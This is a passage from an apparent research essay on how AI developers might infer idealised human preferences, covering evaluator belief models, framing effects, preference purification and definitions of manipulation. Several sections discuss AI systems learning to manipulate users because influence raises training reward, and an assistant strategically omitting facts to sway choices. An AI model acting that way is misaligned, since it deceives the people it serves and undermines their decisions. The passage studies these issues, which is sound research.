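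People reading a log don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with features, the properties of an outcome that a person cares about. One part of their belief model describes which features each outcome really has, and another describes which features the evaluator thinks she sees. They assume that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its features, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. This is a simplification, because a feature such as scariness may improve one story and spoil another.

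In this version, the developer can recover the evaluator's values if the features of every possible outcome are some combination of the features she believes she has seen. In one example, an evaluator rates computer code and cares about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code works. She rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because she never believes she is looking at a security flaw, her ratings contain no information about how she values them, and a developer could infer that she likes them. If she also rates a fifth piece and notices a security flaw in it, the developer can recover all her values, even though she still misses the flaw in the earlier piece.

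She can therefore make many mistakes, provided she sometimes recognises each kind of problem that matters. This is a much weaker requirement than full information, but she still can't meet it for flaws that no human would ever recognise without help, which are the ones that worry people most about very capable AI systems. The developer would first need to help her see at least a few examples of such flaws, much as the white lines did. So belief models are unlikely to replace assistance to judges, although they could reduce how much judges need.

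The developer also needs a belief model, and Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. They rely on evidence that, for many human concepts, a weighted sum of the numbers inside such a model can indicate whether the concept is present. The developer would first run the model on what the evaluator saw and fit weights that predict her scores. He would then run it on the full record of what happened and apply the same weights. The result estimates how she would have scored the outcome if she had understood it, assuming that understanding it would not change what she wants. This would be an idealised preference, computed for one outcome and corrected for one kind of defect.

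This works only if the first run reproduces the evaluator's misunderstandings. If the model notices a flaw that she missed, the fitted weights will wrongly imply that she approves of the flaw. When she lacks information, the developer can withhold the same information from the model. When she has the information but cannot understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model can imitate a person's mistakes in what it writes while still representing the truth internally, which would make the fitted weights wrong.

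One could instead ask evaluators what they believe. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators how confident they were, from 0 to 100 per cent, that each output was correct. But they paid bonuses that discouraged answers of 50 per cent and did not reward accurate confidence, and they warn against treating the answers as true probabilities. Better incentives could solve that problem. It would be harder to get an evaluator to report a belief about something that never occurred to her, such as a security flaw she did not think to look for.

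### The same behaviour, opposite wants

All of this assumes that the evaluator gives higher scores to what she believes is better. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer about a person's wants without assuming anything about how she acts on them.

Suppose an AI assistant could predict everything Anna would do in any situation, including keeping her pension contributions at 3 per cent. She might be perfectly rational and want to contribute 3 per cent. She might be perfectly anti-rational, always doing what she wants least, and hate contributing 3 per cent. Or she might be indifferent to everything and act purely from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so the assistant cannot tell them apart by observing her more. Asking her does not help either, because her answer is also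 behaviour, and an anti-rational Anna would give whichever answer served her worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and other errors. If the behaviour is π, then p(R) = π. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward as its negative. Giving it the opposite reward function cancels the reversal:

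$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

This also applies to the explanation most people would give, that Anna wants a comfortable old age but misunderstands the scheme. Reversing both her wants and her way of pursuing them leaves the prediction unchanged. Any wants can fit her behaviour, given a suitable planner. An assistant that assumed nothing about her rationality would therefore have no safe policy. Whatever it did, under some possible set of wants it would fall short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

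Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, doesn't rule out the three strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. With a short extra instruction to run the planner on the reward function, any such program can also produce Anna's behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of her behaviour. The three strange explanations are barely longer than that description, which puts them among the simplest available. The one for rational Anna, for example, lists what she does and adds that she gets a reward for doing exactly that. The reversed version of any explanation is also about as simple as the original.

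The proofs depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the strange ones, because it would have to specify exactly how each bias affects each decision. For example, in one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

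The result applies to belief models too. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators tend to choose what they believe is better, with some random error, though they acknowledge that real people do not fit this description. If the developer in the log example assumed instead that the evaluator scored everything backwards, the same two scores would imply that she valued a success at −1 and a hidden failure at 2.

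### Who supplies the assumptions?

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the same result applies to these judgements, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them would let an AI system infer the rest from data. Assuming that people are rational apart from random mistakes is not enough, because many mistakes are systematic. If Anna puts off the same form every January, a system built on that assumption will eventually infer that she doesn't want to send it.

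Few people would object if an assistant assumed that Anna does not always do what she wants least. Given that assumption, her false belief about the pension is fairly easy to separate from what she wants. If she changes her contribution rate after the assistant explains the rule about her employer's contributions, that is good evidence that the belief had kept her from doing what she wanted, unless the explanation also changed what she wanted.

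Anna's wishes are much harder to infer if she knows the rule and still leaves the rate alone for another five years. An assistant that assumes people put too much weight on the present will treat her inaction as procrastination, while one that assumes they weigh the present as they see fit will conclude that she cares relatively little about being 80. The rules of the scheme don't show which assumption is right, so whoever chooses it partly decides what the assistant concludes Anna wants.

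Developers could choose the assumptions used to separate false beliefs from preferences, but they would probably build in the views of their own culture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If a foundation model supplied the assumptions, they would presumably come from the people who wrote its training data. A theory of rational choice may not be more neutral, because people disagree about what rationality requires. The psychologists Slovic and Tversky found this when they asked participants about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory. After the psychologists argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds about which was rational.

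Anna has the best claim to decide which of her own choices are mistakes. An assistant could ask her whether she regards the past five years as procrastination, and for many purposes it should. But her answer may depend on what she has recently read about pensions, or on what the assistant has just asked her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

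## Do people have preferences free of framing effects?

If Anna wrongly believes that she will lose her employer's contributions, someone can correct her. But she might also reject a pension contribution rate when told that it "costs £60 a month" and accept the same rate when told that it "adds £120 a month". She would have made no factual mistake, so it is harder to see what an idealisation procedure should correct.

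Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the sure option. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under one programme, while the other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of the second group chose the sure option.

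The two groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each additional life matters a little less to them than the one before. Suppose the felt value of a number of lives is its square root, with a minus sign for deaths. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2, so the sure option looks better. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

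Tversky and Kahneman compare framing effects to the way mountains look from different places. If one peak looks taller than another at first and shorter after a walker moves, she knows that one of her impressions is wrong, even if she can't tell which. But Tversky and Kahneman know of no objective standard for decisions comparable to a mountain's true height.

### What the two votes reveal

Each student saw only one version, so the share who would have switched can only be inferred. If the two groups were alike and the wording pushes people in only one direction, everyone who chose the sure option when it was described as 400 deaths would also have chosen it when it was described as 200 lives saved. So 22 per cent would choose the sure option in both versions, 28 per cent would choose the gamble in both, and the remaining 50 per cent would switch.

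Getting from these choices to preferences takes two more assumptions, which Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, state explicitly. The wording must not alter what people actually prefer, and people who would choose the same option in both versions must really prefer it. The share of these consistent choosers who prefer the sure option is then

$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0+(1-Y_1)}=\frac{0.22}{0.22+0.28}=0.44$$

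where Y₁ is the share who chose it in the version about lives saved and Y₀ the share in the version about deaths. With groups this small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 34 to 54 per cent, so the experiment does not establish which programme most consistent choosers prefer.

The share of the whole population that prefers the sure option depends on the half who switch. It is 22 per cent if none of the switchers really prefers that option, and 72 per cent if all of them do. It is a majority only if more than 56 per cent of the switchers prefer the sure option, which cannot be determined from the votes. The calculation also assumes that each switcher has a preference. Both programmes lead to 400 deaths on average, so some students may have had no preference between them.

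The results are weaker still if the wording pushes some people the other way. Suppose that 10 per cent of students gamble when they read about lives saved but choose the sure option when they read about deaths. Then only 12 per cent choose the sure option in both versions and 18 per cent choose the gamble in both, so the share of consistent choosers who prefer the sure option falls to 40 per cent. If nobody knows how many people switch in this direction, anything from 0 to 94 per cent of the population could prefer the sure option.

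### From consistent choosers to everyone

The 44 per cent figure applies to everyone if a person's tendency to switch is unrelated to what she prefers. Goldin and Reck call this condition consistency independence and expect it to fail in many cases. For instance, the frame may mostly sway people who have little at stake, and those people may also tend to prefer one of the options.

One way to learn about switchers is to make the frame easier to resist. In a hypothetical example from Goldin and Reck, 40 per cent of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent do when they have to opt out. So 40 per cent share their data either way, 35 per cent refuse either way, and 25 per cent accept the default. If a simpler form changes the figures to 45 and 50 per cent, another 5 per cent of customers share consistently and another 15 per cent refuse consistently. Only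 a quarter of the customers who stopped following the default want to share, compared with 53 per cent of those who were consistent from the start, so it would have been a mistake to assume the same rate for both groups.

Goldin and Reck also analyse real data from a large American company that changed its pension scheme in 1998. Before the change, new employees had to opt in, and 49 per cent enrolled. Afterwards the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 86 per cent stayed in. On the assumptions above, 63 per cent of employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 78 per cent of those preferred to enrol. The estimate for everyone depends on what one assumes about the rest:

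| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

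All but the first of these assumptions imply that a clear majority wanted the pension. Some evidence also suggests that the method detects real preferences. Employees kept the company's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and in groups whose members tended to leave sooner, fewer people seemed to want to enrol.

However, the method removes only the framing effect. If an employee stays out of the pension under both defaults because she wrongly thinks she can never keep her employer's contributions, the method still counts her as a consistent chooser who prefers not to enrol. The results also describe a population, so an employer could use them to choose a default, but an assistant could not use them to determine whether Anna is one of the 75 per cent of employees who want to enrol.

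### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more cautious rule for individuals. It ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y, in any frame, when x is available. If C(X, d) stands for the options she is willing to choose from the set X in frame d, then

$$x\,P^{*}\,y \iff y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } d \text{ and every } X \text{ containing } x \text{ and } y$$

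They prove that these rankings are never circular, however erratic the choices are, and that any other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options.

In the disease problem, the rule ranks the sure option higher for 22 per cent of students and the gamble higher for 28 per cent. It gives no ranking for the 50 per cent who switch, because they would choose each programme in one of the versions. Bernheim and Rangel recommend living with this ambiguity. Goldin and Reck object that the switchers are exactly the people whose behaviour depends on the frame, so the rule gives no guidance to someone who has to choose a frame. The rule is also hard to apply, because an observer usually sees a person choose in only one frame.

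The rule can even fail to identify an obvious mistake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 students made two choices at once. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three per cent chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected amount to a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other students the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one. But because most people choose the worse combination when the choices are separate, Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank the better one above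 it.

Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard choices that people made in confusing or manipulative situations, if she justifies doing so. The justification is easy here, because the combined version shows a sure loss of $10 that the separate version hides. An idealiser can say with some confidence that the students wanted the better gamble all along. For the disease problem, however, Tversky and Kahneman say that it is not obvious which preference to give up, even after comparing the two versions.

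### Is there a rational person underneath?

Economists who study human error often treat choices that vary with the frame as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned properly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is very close to a definition of idealised preferences.

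In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that purification assumes a person is a rational agent inside a psychological shell, the picture that Sugden warned against. Psychologists have explained many of the errors, but the economists who rely on this picture offer no psychological explanation of how the inner agent would arrive at complete and consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues also doubt that the inner agent could be the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. They argue that reflective thinking evolved later and mainly supports the automatic kind, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce consistent preferences by itself.

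They illustrate the problem with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better for him overall. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is at the front without making a reasoning error. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and there would be little reason to treat that ranking as Joe's.

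This is a serious objection to the assumption that idealised preferences are always free of framing effects, because SuperReasoner is already about as idealised as anyone could ask for. But some choices that depend on a frame may still be correctable. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than she needs to for identical electricity has probably made a mistake, because the prices can be ranked objectively. They contrast this with an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in which students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but neither price is the correct one.

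Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of two things after considering everything she takes to be relevant. If the position of the cake is irrelevant, a person who reasons well cannot judge the cake better only when it is at the front. Infante and colleagues reply that she might judge neither option better and still take whichever is nearer. Hausman does not claim that a person who reasons well can rank every pair of options.

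In his published response, Hausman questioned the claims by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. He also distinguished his position from that of the behavioural economists they criticise, and *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach. His position is more modest because he denies that satisfying preferences, even purified ones, is what makes someone's life go well, and uses them only as evidence of what is good for her. An economist can improve that evidence by throwing out choices that people made while distracted, without supposing that those people have a complete underlying ranking. An AI developer could do the same with ratings, which would give better evidence on some questions but would not answer all of them.

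*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing how well a person reasons from how well her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences are those that meet the second, structural standard, purification doesn't have to assume an inner agent who does the reasoning. This may well answer the charge of bad psychology. But in the disease problem, a student who switches answers between framings can make them consistent by changing either one. Tversky and Kahneman had already complained that a demand for coherence gives no guidance on how to resolve an inconsistency.

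### Preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists think people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. Baruch Fischhoff subtitled his 1991 article on asking people about their values "Is There Anything in There?" If the switchers in the disease problem constructed their answers this way, there is no true percentage between 22 and 72 for a better method to find. Goldin and Reck allow for this possibility, and say that someone who accepts it can limit the analysis to the consistent choosers.

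A constructed preference need not be arbitrary in every respect. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that irrelevant numbers could influence people's choices, but that the choices were orderly once the number was fixed, a pattern they called coherent arbitrariness. Suppose a shopper would pay up to £8 for one bottle of wine and £12 for a better one after thinking of a low number, but up to £12 and £18 after thinking of a high number. She values the second bottle more in both cases. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, buying the first bottle is better for her than going without if it costs £7, and worse if it costs £13. The rule gives no ranking if it costs £10. Her preference about the first bottle is free of framing effects when the price is below £8 or above £12, and an assistant shopping for her could rely on it at those prices.

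It is also not always clear what counts as a frame. Tversky and Kahneman asked 183 people whether they would still pay $10 for a theatre ticket after losing a $10 note, and 88 per cent said yes. Only 46 per cent of another 200 people said they would buy a second ticket after losing the first. This looks like a framing effect, since both groups imagined being $10 poorer and without a ticket, but someone who considered both situations might still feel that paying twice for one play is different from losing cash. Frisch separates true framing effects from "pseudo" ones, which show that psychologists were wrong about what should affect a decision. An idealiser who classified the lost ticket as irrelevant could therefore remove something the person cares about. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that analysts may disagree about where to draw this line.

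### Frames in the ratings that train AI

The same arithmetic applies to RLHF. Suppose a developer shows answer A first to half the raters and second to the other half. If 80 per cent choose A when it comes first, 50 per cent choose it when it comes second, and no rater picks whichever answer comes second, then 50 per cent prefer A in either position, 20 per cent prefer B in either position, and 30 per cent pick whichever comes first. Pooling the ratings gives A 65 per cent of the votes, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.62. Among the raters whose choice doesn't depend on the order, 71 per cent prefer A, which corresponds to a gap of 0.92.

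Randomising the order prevents either answer from gaining an unfair advantage, but it also pulls the result towards an even split. Goldin and Reck make the same point about a referendum with two wordings, where averaging could defeat a proposal that needs more than a simple majority. A pooled result of 50 per cent might mean that half the raters firmly prefer each answer, or that every rater picks whichever answer appears first. The reward model would learn the same thing in both cases. The developer could distinguish them by comparing the results for each order, but Lambert remarks that few people have studied the details of rating pages, which suggests that such checks are uncommon.

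Randomising the order does not remove framing within the answers, such as the two descriptions of Anna's 6 per cent rate. To keep the reward model from scoring one wording higher, a developer could write the same advice in both wordings, show each version to different raters, and give both the same reward, but she would still have to decide what that reward should be.

### Choosing when no frame is neutral

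She could average the results. In the disease problem, support for the sure option was 72 per cent in one version and 22 per cent in the other. The average is 47 per cent, which would narrowly favour the gamble. But this depends on which versions she includes. If a third version mentioned both the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths, and 60 per cent chose the sure option, the average would rise to 51 per cent and favour the sure option. An average is also a poor guide to what one person wants. If a student would choose the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, it does not follow that she wants the choice made by a coin toss.

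She could instead abstain and treat neither choice as a mistake. This is the most honest response if the switchers have no underlying preference, and an AI system could follow it by not claiming to know better than the user. But the system would still have to frame the options somehow. Thaler and Sunstein point out that something has to go at the front of the cafeteria counter. Similarly, an assistant that explains a pension has to choose some wording.

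Tversky and Kahneman also suggest choosing a frame by asking how the outcome will feel when it happens. If Anna will hardly notice £60 less a month, the description that makes it sound painful is a poor guide. But they add that a frame can change the experience itself. Someone who thinks of the £60 as the price of security may mind it less each month than someone who thinks of it as a loss. An assistant that picks the description may then affect how Anna feels about her pension for years.

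Finally, one can show the person both frames, as a debate might, and ask which she endorses. The statistician Leonard Savage did something similar on his own when he first encountered the Allais paradox. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $500,000, a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. His own theory of rational choice did not allow both preferences. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, and the other 11 offered the same choice in both pairs. This persuaded him to keep his theory, although he still felt drawn to his original answers.

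Savage endorsed the frame that suited a theory he already accepted, but most people have no such theory. Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see the frames may also influence their answer. Still, asking works well when one frame reveals something that the other hides, as with the $10 loss, and it leaves the decision to the person whose preferences they are. If Anna reads both descriptions of the 6 per cent rate and picks it, her assistant can act on that. But if she was undecided until then, the assistant has not discovered a preference she held before it asked.

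## Can manipulation be defined without already knowing the ideal?

An assistant that shows Anna both descriptions of the 6 per cent rate helps her decide. If it shows her only "adds £120 a month" because that wording gets more people to sign up, it seems to manipulate her, even though the description is accurate. Idealised preferences should be free of manipulation, false beliefs and framing effects, so anyone working them out has to know which influences to remove.

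The definition of manipulation as influence a person would reject if she saw it clearly already relies on an idealised version of that person. If Anna's idealised preferences are in turn defined as those she would have without manipulation, nobody can apply either definition before applying the other. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation in ways that avoid this circle, mostly with human manipulators in mind.

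### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The one-sided pension advice fits this definition. So does the case of a man who gets his partner to clean the house by lying that her mother is coming to visit. Susser and colleagues think manipulation differs from other kinds of influence in that people feel played when they discover it.

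Guilt trips are harder to explain as hidden influence. If Anna's mother sighs every Sunday that she will end up supporting a penniless daughter, Anna knows what her mother is doing, but most people would still call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once Anna knows about the influence, she can take it into account like any other. That is hard to accept if she raises her contributions just to stop the sighing. Some philosophers say instead that only the influencer's intention has to be hidden. But Robert Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) that a teenager who nags for a new phone makes his intention clear.

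Covertness is also too broad a criterion when the influence comes from an AI system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or even that it is operating, and that it is unclear which of these matters. If a chatbot's influence on Anna were covert whenever she didn't know why it chose its words, almost all its influence on her would be covert.

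### Bypassed reason, trickery and pressure

Other definitions depend on how the influence affects a person's thinking. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, a hidden message in a film could make viewers buy Coke without any thought, and it seems natural to call this manipulation because it bypasses their reason. Taken strictly, this standard excludes nearly every familiar tactic. A guilt trip gives its target plenty to think about, and a politician who quotes the Bible only to make religious voters feel that he is like them depends on their reasoning, because they have to draw that conclusion themselves. If the standard is loosened to cover any non-rational influence, then showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does and wearing a suit to a job interview would also count as manipulation.

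A more promising idea is to define manipulation as trickery, which makes someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, is a clear case. A manipulator need not lie. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the trickery view avoids the counterexamples that defeated accounts based on hidden influence or bypassed reason, but it still fails. Nagging and peer pressure, for example, can be manipulative without giving anybody a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

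The trickery view also depends partly on the ideal. Anyone can check whether a plane crashed, but judging whether Anna's mother has made her too afraid of poverty requires knowing how afraid Anna ought to be, which is one of the things idealisation was meant to settle. Some philosophers avoid this problem by using the influencer's own standards, so that a manipulator is someone who offers reasons he himself thinks are bad. Anna's mother then doesn't count as a manipulator if she sincerely believes that her daughter is heading for ruin. It is also unclear what an AI system's own standards would be.

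Defining manipulation as a form of pressure explains the nagging case. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it because he is intimidated, though he is not convinced that he needs it. The doctor has made refusing unpleasant, but not unpleasant enough to count as coercion. Iago does not use this kind of pressure, and most philosophers who describe manipulative pressure accept that manipulation also takes other forms.

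One could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That covers most tactics people have names for, but it does not explain what they have in common, so it gives little guidance about new tactics an AI system might discover. Noggle has since proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives the person a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement. But to apply this to Anna, we need to know what her better judgement is. When she gives in to her mother after five years at 3 per cent, she may be acting against it or finally acting on it.

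### Influence that would work whatever its content

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers a test that requires no view about Anna's better judgement. If a fiery speaker could convince his audience of anything at all, that counts against the way he convinces them. Researchers could try this with an assistant. Suppose it uses some technique to persuade 80 of 100 users to pay 6 per cent into their pensions, then uses the same technique to persuade 80 of another 100 to pay in nothing. The technique clearly doesn't depend on the merits of pensions. If only 10 of the second group had agreed, the case for saving would presumably have helped persuade the first group.

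However, most people love the town they grew up in, and would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. Hardly anyone regards this as manipulation. The test also misses influences that work only because of their content, and Carlsmith gives two examples.

He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on him. He could regard the novel as brainwashing or as showing him a more compelling way of life, and he knows he would take the second view after reading it. In the other example, people who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine come to see that time as the highest good. The machine gives their brains very strong reward signals of the same kind that travel, fine food and love produce. It may have made them addicts, or it may have shown them how good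 these experiences are.

Both examples undermine the idea that manipulation is influence a person would reject if she understood it. That idea handles ordinary cases well. Anna would be angry if she learned that her assistant had recommended a fund because the fund's manager paid for the recommendation. But the novel's readers can know exactly what it did to them and still be glad they read it. Their approval, which Carlsmith calls "self-ratification" and considers "too cheap," proves little about whether they were manipulated, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might also be glad of the brainwashing.

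### What the circle does

The novel shows the problem with defining manipulation and the idealised self in terms of each other. If the novel is not manipulative, the altruist's idealised self has read it, has become an egoist and approves of it, which confirms that it is not manipulative. If it is manipulative, his idealised self has not been influenced by it, still cares about other people and rejects a book that would change this, which confirms that it is manipulative. Both answers are consistent with the definitions, so the definitions cannot determine whether the novel is manipulative.

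Some influences can't consistently be classed as either manipulation or not manipulation. For example, a book might convince every reader that no book should ever change anyone's values, while people who haven't read it are happy for books to change theirs. If the book is not manipulation, the idealised person has read it and rejects its influence, so it is manipulation. If it is manipulation, the idealised person hasn't read it and doesn't object to its influence, so it is not manipulation.

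The circularity is harmless when people would judge an influence the same way whether or not they had been exposed to it. Anna would object to the paid recommendation once she learned about the payment, whether or not she had followed it. The circularity becomes a problem when an influence changes the values she would use to judge it. This is less common than ordinary deception, but an AI system that talks with someone every day for years could plausibly change their values in this way.

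### What researchers could measure in an AI system

Carroll and colleagues describe four elements that a definition of manipulation by AI systems could use, but they do not settle on one definition. They focus on manipulation that no designer intended, which a system might learn by imitating manipulative text or because influencing people raises its reward.

| Element | What it means | How one might measure it | Main difficulty |
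|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | Map the causes of the reward, and look for a path that runs from the system's actions through the user's state of mind | It may be unclear what belongs on the map, and a system may not act on its incentives |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve an objective | Change whether a tactic works, and see whether the system changes its behaviour | Researchers have not agreed on a test |
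| Covertness | The person does not know how the system is trying to change her | Ask her, or test how well she can predict the system | She may be wrong or too ready to say yes, and even the designers may not know |
| Harm | The influence leaves her worse off | Compare what happened with what would have happened without it | Someone has to choose the comparison and judge which changes are bad |

Researchers could test for intent in an assistant that leaves the employer's contributions out of 40 per cent of its answers to people who don't know about them. They would tell it that a user will see the contributions on her payslip anyway, so leaving them out can't affect her decision. If the share of omissions falls to 5 per cent, the assistant's behaviour depends on whether the omission could affect the decision, which looks like planning. If the share stays at 40 per cent, the omission is more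 likely to be a habit.

Incentives may matter most in practice, because developers can change them. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant part of the manipulation that systems learn. They also think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but does not agree. By that standard Anna's mother is coercing her, which seems too strong.

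Harm is the part of the definition that brings back the ideal. One can investigate a system's incentives and intent, and what the user knows about it, without deciding what she ought to want, but judging harm requires a standard of comparison. The simplest standard is the user as she was before, but people change anyway, often for the better. Another is how she would have changed without the system, but she might have become more extreme in her politics, and it isn't obvious why that should be the standard. Some researchers leave harm out and count all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more.

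### Aims, lists and disclosure

The most direct way to avoid the circularity is to define manipulation by the influencer's aims or methods, whatever the result. The philosopher Michael Klenk holds that a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals any reasons to that person. An assistant that tells Anna about the extra £120 but leaves out the £60 because this raises sign-ups would fit that description.

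An assistant has to frame a choice somehow, but this does not entitle it to use whichever frame gets the result it wants. A defender of the assistant could argue that framing is unavoidable, as it is for surgeons, who must mention either a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate first. Noggle answers this defence with the example of a man on his way to a job interview in a packed subway carriage. The man is bound to bump into other passengers, but he is not entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

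If manipulation is defined by the influencer's aims, we can classify the egoist novel without knowing whether egoism is right. A writer who believes in egoism and wants to show readers its attractions is not manipulating them, but an AI system that produced the same text to make people easier to exploit would be. An idealiser, however, has to decide what to do about the readers. Both groups have read the same words and changed in the same way, so it would be odd to give only one group its old values back. A definition based on aims can therefore help developers decide how a system should behave, but it does not settle which preferences an idealiser should remove.

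One could also give up on a definition and rely on clear cases. Noggle lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including gaslighting, emotional blackmail and exaggerating the advantages of one option. Shlomo Cohen argues that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest examples, with no sharp boundary. Cass Sunstein, who wants a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

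An idealiser could likewise remove only the effects of the clear cases. This would deal with much manipulation, but the lists describe what people do to each other, and an AI system that can try thousands of wordings on millions of users may find methods that have no name. An idealiser also shouldn't always undo the effects of a clear case. Suppose a woman has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Without his influence, she might have lost sight of what she had decided for herself. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who thinks a technology reduces people's autonomy needs evidence beyond the manipulation itself.

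One could also require that an influence still work once the person knows about it. The philosopher Alan Strudler describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. This is fairly easy to test. Suppose that 70 of 100 users choose 6 per cent after reading the one-sided answer. Another 100 read the same answer with a note saying that the assistant chose this wording because it gets more people to sign up, and only 50 of them choose 6 per cent. Some of the influence probably depended on concealment, although the note itself may have put some people off.

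This test is attractive because it relies on asking real people instead of predicting what ideal ones would say. It also fits well with debate, in which an opponent has a reason to disclose the influence. But nagging easily passes the test, and so do the egoist novel and the bliss machine, which work even on people who know what to expect. The test is therefore better as a minimum standard than as a definition.

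### Is the everyday concept confused?

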